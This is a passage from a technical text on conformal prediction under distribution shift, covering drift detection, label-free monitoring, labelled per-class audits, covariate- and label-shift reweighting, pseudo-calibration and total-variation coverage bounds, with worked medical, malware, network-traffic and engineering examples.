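The weighted martingale detected harmful changes in the relation between input and label faster than an earlier sequential test that tracks how often sets miss the true label. With the false-alarm probability set at 1%, the martingale took an average of 116 cases to detect the change in the medical data, against 537 for the earlier test. The delays were 190 and 603 cases on the bicycle rental data, and 173 and 803 on the superconductor data. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as the weighted one, so the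 benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms. These delays count labelled cases, so if biopsy results take six weeks, the hospital has to add six weeks.

Operators should also measure coverage directly, by period and by class, because the martingale doesn't show how many patients are affected. *VX-One* (2026) presents a malware detector with a 90% target whose weekly coverage stayed between 89.5% and 93.5% for twelve weeks after calibration. For malicious files alone, the lowest weekly figure was 88.4%. But steady weekly coverage is weak evidence that coverage will hold in the first week of a new attack. On a separate challenge set, made up almost entirely of unknown malware families, only 27% of the malicious files had prediction sets containing the true label.

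### Signals that need no labels

Without labels, the hospital can still compare new inputs, or the model's outputs on them, with the calibration data. One approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If its error rate, averaged over the two groups, is e, the two distributions differ by at least 1 − 2e in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. An error rate of 40% therefore means a difference of at least 0.2. *VX-One* proves this bound and warns that a classifier's failure to separate the groups does not prove that the distributions match, since a better classifier might have separated them.

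A detected difference may also be harmless. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, an outside set of 789 lymphoma samples differed from the original data in a two-sample test (p = 0.017). Yet the conformal model misclassified 26 of them, or about 3%, at a 95% confidence level.

Malware analysts use p-values to decide which individual predictions to trust. Transcend (Jordaney and colleagues, 2017) compares a new app with past examples of the class the classifier predicts for it. The app's *credibility* is the share of those examples with scores at least as high as its own. If its credibility falls below a threshold for that class, the system quarantines the app for an analyst. The original version needed a great deal of computation. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) reduced this by using a separate calibration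 set or cross-validation, and tested the result on apps from 2014 to 2019.

Credibility is a p-value, so some apps must have low credibility even without drift. Barbero and colleagues are therefore wrong to interpret low credibility as a high probability that an app has drifted from the training data. Missing an app that has drifted is more dangerous than flagging one that hasn't. Barbero and colleagues describe a new malware family whose recorded features look just like those of harmless apps. The classifier would label it harmless with high credibility, and the system would let it through.

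Later methods try to detect drift in whole malware families. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) train decision trees on successive periods and measure how much the rules change. They use Transcendent, a system by Barbero and colleagues, as a baseline. Their most reliable version compares which features matter in successive two-month periods. It was the only one whose drift measure correlated positively with loss of accuracy for every pair of families. However, training a new tree for each period requires new labels.

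### When the dashboard reports a perfect model

Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, tested label-free monitoring on detectors of network attacks. They trained models on traffic from 2017 and applied them to traffic from 2018, then did the reverse. The traffic had seven classes, six of them attacks. With per-class thresholds and a 90% target, the main model's prediction sets covered 15.3% of the 2018 traffic and, in the reverse test, 26.3% of the 2017 traffic. One variant's sets covered only 1.6% of the 2018 traffic.

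A common way to estimate accuracy without labels is to set a confidence threshold so that the share of calibration cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The estimate is then the share of new cases above that threshold. One neural network labelled everything harmless and detected no attacks, but it was so confident that the method estimated its accuracy at 100%. Its true accuracy was 28.5% in one direction and 44.9% in the other. In twelve trials of choosing among candidate models, the method never picked the best one, and in six it picked a model that missed every attack. Agreement between two models was little better as a guide, because two models that both label everything harmless agree perfectly.

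The *abstention rate*, the share of prediction sets that don't contain exactly one label, was the only label-free signal that worked in all twelve trials. For the main model, it rose from near 10% on familiar data to 84% on the 2018 traffic. In the reverse direction, it rose to 54%. On the 2018 traffic, the remaining single-label sets were right 97.9% of the time and accounted for nearly all of the 15.3% overall coverage, so hardly any of the other sets contained the true label, and many were probably empty. In the reverse direction, single-label sets were right only 42.3% of the time, so an operator can't assume that they are reliable after a shift.

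These results come from one pair of datasets recorded on test networks. A high abstention rate is a warning that is easy to compute, but a normal rate does not rule out a mismatch between calibration and deployment data, because a model that is as confident on new data as it was on old data will continue to give single labels, even if they are wrong.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

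If doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis but the patients stay the same, the inputs, the model's outputs and the prediction set sizes don't change, so no test based on them can detect the revision. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that the problem remains even with unlimited labelled data from before the shift and unlimited unlabelled data from after it.

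Their proof compares two hypothetical populations at a new clinic whose photographs are identical. In both, 30% of the photographs show an unusual kind of mole to which the model assigns a very low probability of melanoma. One in seven of the other photographs, or 10% of the total, shows melanoma. The populations differ only in that none of the unusual moles is a melanoma in the first, while all of them are in the second.

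In the second population, three quarters of melanomas are unusual moles. Even if the prediction sets include melanoma for all the other melanomas, 90% coverage for melanoma requires including it for at least 86.7% of the unusual moles, because 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 86.7% = 90%. A rule that sees no labels must do the same in the first population, where each of these inclusions is wrong. Together they add 0.3 × 86.7%, or 0.26 diagnoses, to the average set there. The rule can avoid these additions only by giving up the guarantee in the second population.

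Always listing every diagnosis would be valid in both populations, so the theorem rules out only sets that are both valid and as small as possible. The earlier result about coverage at every input concerns what we can learn from a finite sample of a single population. Here, more photographs would not help because they would look the same in both populations.

An assumption that links the old and new populations can avoid the problem. Covariate shift assumes that the relation from input to label is fixed, which rules out two populations with the same distribution of inputs but different labels. The new inputs are then enough to correct the thresholds if the old data include similar cases. Label shift assumes that each class keeps its distribution of scores, so the old per-class thresholds remain valid. Assuming a limit on how far the old and new populations can differ also helps.

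Correcting for a shift requires the right assumption about what changed. In simulations of pure label shift with a 90% target, Han and colleagues found that the old per-class thresholds covered at least 88.7% of the worst class on average. Reweighting as if only the inputs had shifted reduced this to between 79.9% and 86.5%. Real data may also violate the label-shift assumption. Ahmed and colleagues used it to estimate that 75% of the 2018 traffic was harmless, and only the true labels showed that the figure was actually 28.5%. The attackers had changed tools, so attacks of the same type no longer looked the same.

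### A labelled audit for every class

When no assumption is credible, Han and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of new cases and setting fresh thresholds. Their audit applies the earlier binomial threshold to each of K classes, with a total risk δ that any class falls short:

1. Collect labelled cases from the new population, with m from a given class.
2. Allow each class a risk of δ/(2K). The factor of two reserves half the total risk for a bound on how far the thresholds can overshoot.
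3. Compute the m scores at the true label and sort them.
4. If (1 − α)^m is greater than δ/(2K), there are too few cases. Set the threshold to infinity, so that every set includes this class.
5. Otherwise, find the smallest k for which P(Binomial(m, 1 − α) ≥ k) is at most δ/(2K), and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is then at least 1 − α in every class at once, whatever the shift was. The population must of course stay stable after the audit. A finite threshold requires

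m ≥ log(δ/(2K)) / log(1 − α).

For ten classes and α = δ = 0.1, this is 51 labels per class, or 510 in total. At δ = 0.05, it is 74 labels per class for 60 classes. For 345 classes, it is 91 per class, or 31,395 in total.

With the minimum of 51 labels per class, the threshold is very cautious because it equals the highest score, and average coverage is 98.1%. With 200 labels per class, the threshold is the 191st-lowest score, and average coverage falls to 95.0%. Halving the permitted overshoot requires about four times as many labels, and Han and colleagues prove that no method based on per-class thresholds can improve on this rate in general.

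Rare classes increase the number of labels needed if the operator can't choose which cases to label. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labeling 31,395 randomly chosen cases left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

### What happens to individual classes after a shift

Han and colleagues also tested what happens without an audit. They calibrated classifiers of human actions and of images before a shift, using either one shared threshold or one per class, and measured coverage after the shift against a target of 90%. Each cell gives coverage for the shared threshold first, then for per-class thresholds.

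| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people | 60 | 88.1%, 88.1% | 69.9%, 77.2% | 3.85, 4.74 |
| Actions, new camera angle | 60 | 92.4%, 92.8% | 80.3%, 87.5% | 4.17, 5.21 |
| Actions, different dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |
| Images with added noise | 100 | 83.8%, 82.4% | 38.7%, 66.9% | 2.56, 3.61 |
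| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1%, 97.4% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.56, 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2%, 94.5% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.88, 13.93 |

After the move from clip art to photographs, overall coverage was 98.1%, which would pass any check of overall coverage, but coverage for one class was 19.2%. Using the old per-class thresholds fixed most of that failure but did not help with the change of sensor. For sketches, they improved coverage for the worst class, but average coverage in the worst tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size. An operator could not have predicted which of these outcomes to expect from the old thresholds alone.

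Recalibrating on a few new labels can give worse coverage than keeping thresholds based on many old ones. For actions by new people, ordinary per-class recalibration with 19 new labels per class gave 75.7% coverage in the worst tenth of classes, while the old thresholds, based on about 334 examples per class, gave 79.3%. Recalibration overtook the old thresholds at about 42 labels per class. The full audit needed 74 labels to produce finite thresholds. Its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary recalibration at 79 labels and still 2.25 times as large at 149. The audit's guarantee covers all 60 classes at once, but its sets are so much larger that it makes most sense when missing any one class would be serious.

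### Using the labels to find likely errors

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) keep the old classifier and train a second model to predict whether it will be right, using a portion of the newly labelled cases, such as half. They use the remaining cases to set the threshold. In the simplest version, for two classes, the second model's estimate replaces the classifier's confidence. If the classifier predicts "tumour" and the second model gives it a 60% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 60% for tumour and 40% for no tumour. Calibrating on these probabilities guarantees overall coverage for the new population.

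Another version guarantees coverage in groups defined by the second model, such as cases where it estimates that the classifier has at most a 70% chance of being right. The guarantee is weaker for cases where the true chance is at most 70%, because the second model puts some cases in the wrong group. If these cases make up 20% of the population and the second model misplaces 2% of all cases, the theorem guarantees only 79% coverage for them instead of 90%.

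Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tumour images, with a classifier trained at one hospital and a new population in which 10% of images came from another hospital. They used between 200 and 2,000 labelled images. Every method was calibrated on the new population and so reached 90% overall coverage, but ordinary conformal prediction covered the unreliable images too rarely. The audited versions covered them more often with sets of similar average size. Retraining the classifier on the same labels gave larger sets that barely distinguished reliable images from unreliable ones.

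This approach can be used when there are too few labels to set a threshold for each class, but it does not guarantee coverage for any particular class. A rare cancer that the second model wrongly scores as easy could still be missing from the prediction sets of most patients who have it.

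## Correcting for a shift whose form is known

The audits in the previous section require labels from the new population. If a hospital can credibly assume that only its mix of patients has changed, or only the frequency of each disease, it can correct its thresholds with unlabelled cases instead.

### Reweighting the calibration scores

Suppose that 80% of a hospital's calibration cases are easy and 20% are hard, and that its threshold covers 94% of the easy ones and 74% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 90%. If the mix changes to half easy and half hard, coverage falls to 84%.

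Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each calibration score a weight w(x), the density of its input in the new population divided by its density in the old one. Here the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an easy case and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a hard one. The threshold for a new input x is the lowest calibration score t that satisfies

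sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration cases scoring at most t ≥ (1 − α) · [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)].

The last term is the new case's own weight. When every weight is 1, the condition reduces to the ordinary rule with its n + 1.

With 800 easy calibration cases weighted 0.625 each and 200 hard ones weighted 2.5 each, the total calibration weight is 500 + 500 = 1,000. A new hard case adds its own weight of 2.5, so the threshold must cover scores with a total weight of at least 0.9 × 1,002.5 = 902.25. The old threshold covers 752 easy cases and 148 hard ones, with a total weight of only 752 × 0.625 + 148 × 2.5 = 840. Suppose a higher threshold covers 97% of easy cases and 83% of hard ones, for a total weight of 900. Raising it to include one more hard score brings the total to 902.5, which is enough. Coverage in the new population is then about 90%.

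The proof adapts the rank argument by supposing that we know all n + 1 cases but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be new. After a covariate shift, the probability that case i is new is proportional to w(xᵢ), because only the new case comes from the new population. The relation from input to label is the same in both populations, so it contributes the same factor whichever case is new. The new score is therefore at or below the weighted quantile of all n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α. As before, treating the unknown new score as infinite doesn't affect whether the true label enters the set.

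This guarantee holds at every sample size, but it requires known weights and an old population that includes every type of input found in the new one. Coverage can also be well above the target, because one heavy calibration case can push the accumulated weight far past the required level. If the new case's own weight exceeds a share α of the total, no finite threshold is high enough and the set includes every label. At a 90% target, this happens when w(x) is more than a ninth of the total calibration weight. With 1,000 calibration cases, a type of patient would have to become over 111 times as common for this to happen, but with 50, a sixfold increase is enough.

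### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make the threshold depend heavily on a few cases. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

In the example this is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640, so the 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. By this rule, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets would rise from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points. A direct large-sample calculation gives a higher figure, 1.4 points, because the heavy weights belong to hard cases, whose prediction sets miss the true label more often.

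Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a 90% target. They created a covariate shift by sampling test cases with probabilities that depended on two of the five inputs. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Exact weights restored average coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split than without the shift. The variation was almost exactly the same as with an unweighted calibration set as large as the weighted set's effective size.

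As with ordinary conformal prediction, an operator may want a guarantee that holds with high confidence for the calibration set in use. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) obtains one by computing the weighted threshold at a stricter level, and also shows how to choose a cap on large weights. In its example, a small group has a weight of about 21 and everyone else has a weight of about 0.99. Because weights average 1 over the old population, this group makes up only about 0.05% of it, and the effective sample size falls by about a sixth. A bound based on the largest weight would instead treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller.

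### Estimating the weights

A hospital rarely knows the weights, but it can estimate them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). With equal numbers of old and new inputs, a hard case has about a 71% chance of being new, and 0.71/0.29 gives the correct weight of about 2.5. With unequal numbers, every weight is off by the same factor, which cancels out of the threshold condition.

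In the wing-section test, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave 91.0% coverage. The test was favourable because it had five inputs and a shift of exactly the form logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes gave a probability of 1, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. *KMM-CP* (2026) replaces the classifier with kernel mean matching, which weights the old inputs so that their averages on many features are close to those of the new inputs.

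Background knowledge can make the weight much easier to estimate. Suppose two hospitals have different proportions of men and women, but patients of the same sex have the same distribution of records at both. The weight then depends only on sex, even if each record contains thousands of measurements. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the second hospital could share just its proportion of men and women and withhold each patient's sex.

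Errors in the weights can reduce coverage. Suppose the estimated weights imply that 35% of new cases are hard when the true share is 50%. A threshold that covers 96% of easy cases and 79% of hard ones then appears to cover 90% of cases overall but actually covers 87.5%. The loss is the 15-point error in the share of hard cases multiplied by the 17-point difference in coverage.

*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that if both the weights and the relation from input to outcome are unknown, any method that guarantees coverage at every sample size must give intervals of infinite expected length for an unbounded outcome. The proof uses such a method to build a test of whether outcomes differ between the populations after accounting for the inputs. Earlier work had proved that no useful test of this kind exists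 without further assumptions.

They therefore settle for a guarantee in large samples, and add a second model to protect against errors in the weights. This model estimates m(t, x), the probability that a case with input x scores at most t. The estimated coverage of a threshold t is

average of m(t, x) over new inputs + average of w(x) · [I(score ≤ t) − m(t, x)] over calibration cases,

where I is 1 if the score is at most t and 0 otherwise. The method uses the lowest t for which this estimate reaches 1 − α. If m is right, the second term averages zero whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the second term cancels any error in m. Statisticians call this property *double robustness*.

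When both models are wrong, the error in the estimated coverage depends on the product of their errors. The threshold that covers 97% of easy cases and 83% of hard ones has a true coverage of 90% in the new population, but the wrong weights alone would give an estimate of 92.1%. If a model m is added that puts coverage at 95% for easy cases and 87% for hard ones, the first term is 91%, the second is −0.1%, and the estimate is 90.9%, less than half as far from the truth. Yang and colleagues bound the coverage loss by a multiple of the product of the two models' errors, plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

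In their simulation, the recommended version of the doubly robust method covered 90% of cases with an average width of 3.3, while ordinary weighting covered 97% with an average width of 7.4. On the airfoil data, the doubly robust method covered 90% with an average width of 25.8, and weighting covered 99% with an average width of 47.7. Weighting gave infinite intervals for more than half the simulated cases and over 90% of the real ones, so the researchers capped its widths at 10 and 50, respectively. Tibshirani and colleagues had found no such excess coverage on the same dataset, which suggests that the weights in this test were much more extreme. Infinite intervals do identify cases with too little relevant calibration data, whereas the doubly robust method applies one threshold to every case and doesn't flag them.

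### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Under label shift, the weight w(y) is the frequency of class y after the shift divided by its frequency before the shift. Because a new case's label is unknown, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) computes a separate threshold for each candidate label, giving the new case that label's weight. If the weights are known, the guarantee again holds at every sample size.

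A hospital can estimate the new frequencies from how often its classifier predicts each class. Suppose 10% of calibration patients have a disease, and the classifier flags 80% of patients with it and 10% of those without. At a new clinic it flags 31% of patients. If a share q of them has the disease, then

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.31,

so q = 0.3. The weights are 0.3/0.1 = 3 for the disease and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for its absence. With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class, and the hospital solves them together using the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class for each true class. This method is known as black box shift estimation.

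The equations have a unique solution only if the classifier's predictions distinguish the classes. More generally, *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) requires that no class's input distribution can be a weighted combination of the others. A weak classifier also magnifies sampling error. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the flagging rate changes q by 1.4 points. If the classifier flagged 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the same error would change q by 10 points.

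Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the correction on three quality grades of white wine, changing their frequencies from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Ordinary conformal sets fell short of the target coverage. Exact weights brought coverage close to the target, and estimated weights gave slightly lower coverage than exact ones. With estimated weights, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

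Label shift should be easier to correct than covariate shift, because it requires one weight per class instead of a weight function over a complicated input. Per-class thresholds remain valid under label shift without weights, so weighting is mainly useful when there are too few calibration cases to set a threshold for each class.

The equations usually give an answer even when the assumption behind them is false, as happened with Ahmed and colleagues' network traffic, so a plausible answer does not confirm the assumption. A clearly impossible answer is a warning that the assumption may be false. For example, if the classifier flagged only 5% of patients at the new clinic, q would be negative, because the classifier should flag 10% of patients even at a clinic where nobody is sick.

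### Shifts caused by the model's own choices

Sometimes the model determines which cases come next. A laboratory might train a model on measured proteins and then make new ones that the model rates highly, or a program might request labels for the inputs whose predictions are most uncertain. If the calibration data played no part in the choice, this is ordinary covariate shift, and the laboratory may know the new distribution exactly because it chose the selection rule. The problem is harder when the same data both guide the selection and calibrate the sets, because the new input then depends on the calibration cases. In 2022 Clara Fannjiang and colleagues extended weighting to this situation. For each calibration case, their method calculates how likely the selection rule would have been to choose that case if the new case had taken its place in the training data. This can require refitting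 the model many times. In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues generalized the approach to several rounds of selection, where every earlier choice also affects the weights. The exact calculation covers all possible orderings of the data and quickly becomes impractical, so they approximate it by considering only the most recent rounds.

### Adapting to changed images without labels

A new camera can change how every class looks without changing how often each class appears. Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes this well. Some methods try to adapt to such changes using unlabelled images, but the earlier impossibility result means that they need some other assumption to guarantee coverage. One such method, introduced by Kevin Kasa and colleagues in 2025, has no coverage guarantee. It rescales the scores according to the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly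 the model spreads its probability over the labels.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) studies *pseudo-calibration*, which uses the classifier's predictions on new images in place of the true labels. A label's score is its negative margin, which is the highest raw output among the other labels minus its own. The predicted label always has the lowest score, so calibrating on predicted labels sets the threshold too low. Barring ties, a finite threshold gives only empty or single-label sets, so coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

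They prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − L − Kρ,

where L is the classifier's average loss on the old data, counting errors in full and narrow successes in part. K limits how fast the margin can change as an image changes, and ρ is the average distance that images of each class have moved. The bound assumes unchanged class frequencies and a limit on how far images can move.

Their improved version keeps the predicted label when entropy is low and substitutes a random one when it is high. Random labels tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold. The researchers set the entropy cut-off to the highest value that still gives the target coverage on labelled old data. The new threshold is never lower than the one from plain pseudo-calibration, but it can still be too low to reach the target coverage.

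The experiments tested the methods at an 80% coverage target on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs with 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), with changes to the images' appearance and added noise. Each cell gives coverage, then average set size. The last column shows the results achievable with labels from the new images.

| Images and shift | Old threshold | Pseudo-calibration | Improved version | Entropy scaling | New labels |
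|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild | 72.1%, 0.73 | 78.4%, 0.80 | 90.1%, 0.97 | 98.9%, 2.01 | 79.8%, 0.81 |
| MNIST, severe | 23.9%, 0.41 | 33.4%, 0.80 | 52.5%, 2.27 | 61.7%, 3.11 | 80.3%, 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 75.9%, 0.91 | 70.0%, 0.79 | 90.1%, 1.46 | 77.2%, 0.95 | 80.2%, 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, severe | 30.0%, 0.83 | 29.1%, 0.79 | 78.4%, 4.84 | 38.6%, 1.24 | 80.0%, 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75.4%, 4.52 | 42.0%, 0.80 | 93.1%, 15.23 | 94.8%, 17.30 | 79.6%, 5.76 |
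| CIFAR-100, severe | 56.0%, 5.01 | 26.4%, 0.81 | 86.1%, 24.56 | 84.2%, 20.47 | 79.7%, 17.05 |

Plain pseudo-calibration was often worse than leaving the old threshold alone. The improved version reached the target in six of nine settings, including three intermediate shifts not in the table, and entropy scaling reached it in five. Coverage under both methods was sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low, and an operator without labels would not know which. Another method, which rescales scores using how poorly a second network reconstructs each image, reached the target every time, but its prediction sets averaged 8.2 of the 10 digits at the mildest shift on MNIST.

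### Engineering predictions under increasing shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets with a 95% coverage target. It tested each model without a shift, then under a soft shift, in which old and new cases overlapped but had different frequencies, and then under a hard shift. In five datasets the hard shift went beyond the training range, for example to concrete older than 28 days or a power plant in its hottest hours. In the other two, it was a new type of engine fault and a change from autumn to winter for an air-quality sensor.

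The table shows six of the methods. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, and a deep ensemble combines several neural networks. Widths are given as fractions of the full range of the predicted quantity.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Average width, hard shift |
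|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Split conformal, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted CQR, finite intervals only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

Weighted CQR looks best, but its figures leave out every case for which it returned an infinite interval. Under hard shift, it did so in 85% of cases on average, and in 98% on the five datasets that went beyond the training range. An infinite interval is the right output there, since the calibration data contain no comparable cases. The few finite intervals could still be wrong. On the concrete dataset, the method returned finite intervals for only 3% of cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

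Under soft shift, the method's abstention rate depended mainly on the effective sample size. It abstained on 76% of cases in the yacht data, where the effective size was 7, and 54% in the building-energy data, where it was 12. On the four datasets with an effective size above 120, it abstained on at most 1%. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of cases with those weights and 26% with estimated ones, so the main obstacle was too little relevant calibration data rather than poorly estimated weights.

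CQR and split conformal prediction failed under hard shift partly because their underlying models were decision trees, which keep predicting the same value once inputs fall outside the training range. On the energy data, the trees predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre for buildings with more glazing than any in training, while the true average was 25.4. CQR covered 4% of these buildings. Gaussian processes covered more cases, but sometimes with intervals too wide to be useful. With one standard setting, a Gaussian process covered every case in the ship-engine data, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of the quantity being predicted.

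On the two datasets where the relation between input and outcome changed, weighted CQR abstained on 37% and 68% of cases and covered 97% and 95% of the rest. No theorem guarantees this coverage, because weights based on inputs cannot correct for a change in that relation.

The aircraft-engine data also showed a calibration error that weighting cannot fix. When the researchers split the data by individual measurement, readings from the same engine appeared in both the training and calibration sets. Fixed-width conformal intervals then covered 90% of readings from new engines, compared with 96% when each engine's data stayed together. In the worst-covered range of remaining engine life, coverage was 78% instead of 90%. This test involved no shift, but the calibration scores were too low because the model had been trained on other readings from the same engines.

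## Allowing for a shift of limited size but unknown form

Reweighting works only if the operator knows what kind of shift has occurred. An operator who doesn't know may still be willing to assume that the new population is not very different from the old one. A higher threshold can then protect against every shift up to a size the operator must choose, whether it affects the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. The higher threshold also makes the prediction sets larger.

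### The total-variation bound

Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, and coverage is the probability that the true label's score is at or below the threshold. If the score distribution moves by at most ρ, coverage therefore falls by at most ρ:

coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − ρ.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) uses this argument to protect a rule that stops an optimization program once its current solution is probably good enough.

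To keep 90% coverage under any shift with ρ = 0.05, the user calibrates at 95%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the threshold moves from the 901st score to the 951st. If no shift occurs, the sets cover about 95% of cases and are larger than necessary. At ρ = 0.10, the user must calibrate at 100%. A shift of that size could replace a tenth of all cases with cases whose true labels score above any finite threshold, so only the set of all labels guarantees 90% coverage in the worst case.

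Most shifts reduce coverage by less than the bound allows. Coverage falls by the full ρ only when the shift replaces covered cases with cases that the sets miss.

### A language model on increasingly different questions

Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, compared the bound with measured coverage. Their method trains a language model by sampling several answers to each question, and uses conformal prediction sets of frequent answers to decide when to stop sampling. They trained and calibrated a model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, with an 88% coverage target, then measured coverage on other benchmarks with the same thresholds.

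| Test questions | Estimated total variation from GSM8K | Lower bound on coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage fell with distance but stayed above the bound each time. The distances are only estimates, based on how often the model solved the questions, how much its responses varied in length and how many words the questions shared with the calibration questions. The relevant distance is the total variation between the score distributions. The total variation between the questions themselves would make the bound useless, because graduate chemistry questions are so easy to tell from grade-school problems that it must be close to 1. For GPQA-Diamond, the 17.5-point drop in coverage implies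 that the distance between the score distributions was at least about 0.17. The estimate of 0.29 is compatible with that, but the chosen features could have made it too low.

Measuring how often the model solves the new questions also requires their correct answers. An operator who has those answers can recalibrate with them, so the test illustrates the bound better than it shows how to apply it.

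### Giving recent data more weight

When data arrive over time, old calibration cases may differ more from the next case than recent ones do. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new case a weight of 1. It then computes the threshold from the weighted scores as under covariate shift, but here the user fixes the weights in advance to reflect how much they trust each case, for example according to its age.

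To bound the loss of coverage, Barber and colleagues imagine that the new case and calibration case i swap places. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole sequence of scores before and after the swap. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

If the data are exchangeable, swapping case i with the new case leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds for any fixed weights. A user who weights the data to guard against drift that never happens therefore loses some precision but keeps the coverage guarantee. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, because a swap alters two places in the sequence. The simple bound of ρ is therefore better when all the calibration cases come from one distribution.

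A common choice is to multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. Suppose there are 1,000 independent calibration cases and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation from one case to the next. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by 10 percentage points. With the decaying weights, it allows a fall of only 2 points, but the threshold is only as precise as one based on about 200 equally weighted cases. Sudden changes are harder to handle. If the distribution changed completely k cases ago, the bound on the loss is 0.99ᵏ, which is about 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

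Barber and colleagues tested this decay rate using full conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target. In one test, they predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states from 3,444 readings taken over two and a half years. Each cell gives coverage, then average interval width.

| Data | Ordinary | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |
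| Electricity, in random order | 89.9%, 0.639 | 90.8%, 0.652 | 90.8%, 0.663 |
| Simulation, sudden changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Simulation, gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |

Coverage of the ordinary intervals fell below the target in the middle of the electricity data, when the transfers were noisier, and recovered later. Putting the readings in random order made them exchangeable and removed the shortfall. Weighting only the threshold widened the intervals, because the model still learned equally from old and new data. Fitting the model mainly to recent data as well made the intervals narrower than the ordinary ones and kept coverage near the target. For this, full conformal prediction must swap the new case's place in time with that of a randomly chosen case before fitting the model, a step that split conformal prediction can skip because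 its model is already fitted.

The operator rarely knows the distances dᵢ, so the bound usually can't be computed without an assumption about the speed of drift. Barber and colleagues point out that choosing sensible weights requires only a qualitative belief, such as that recent cases are more relevant, but they leave open how to choose the best weights.

### Limiting how common each type of case can become

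The total-variation bound is pessimistic partly because it allows for cases unlike any in the calibration data. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, instead use *f-divergences*, a family of measures based on the density ratio between the new and old populations. One member, the χ² divergence, is

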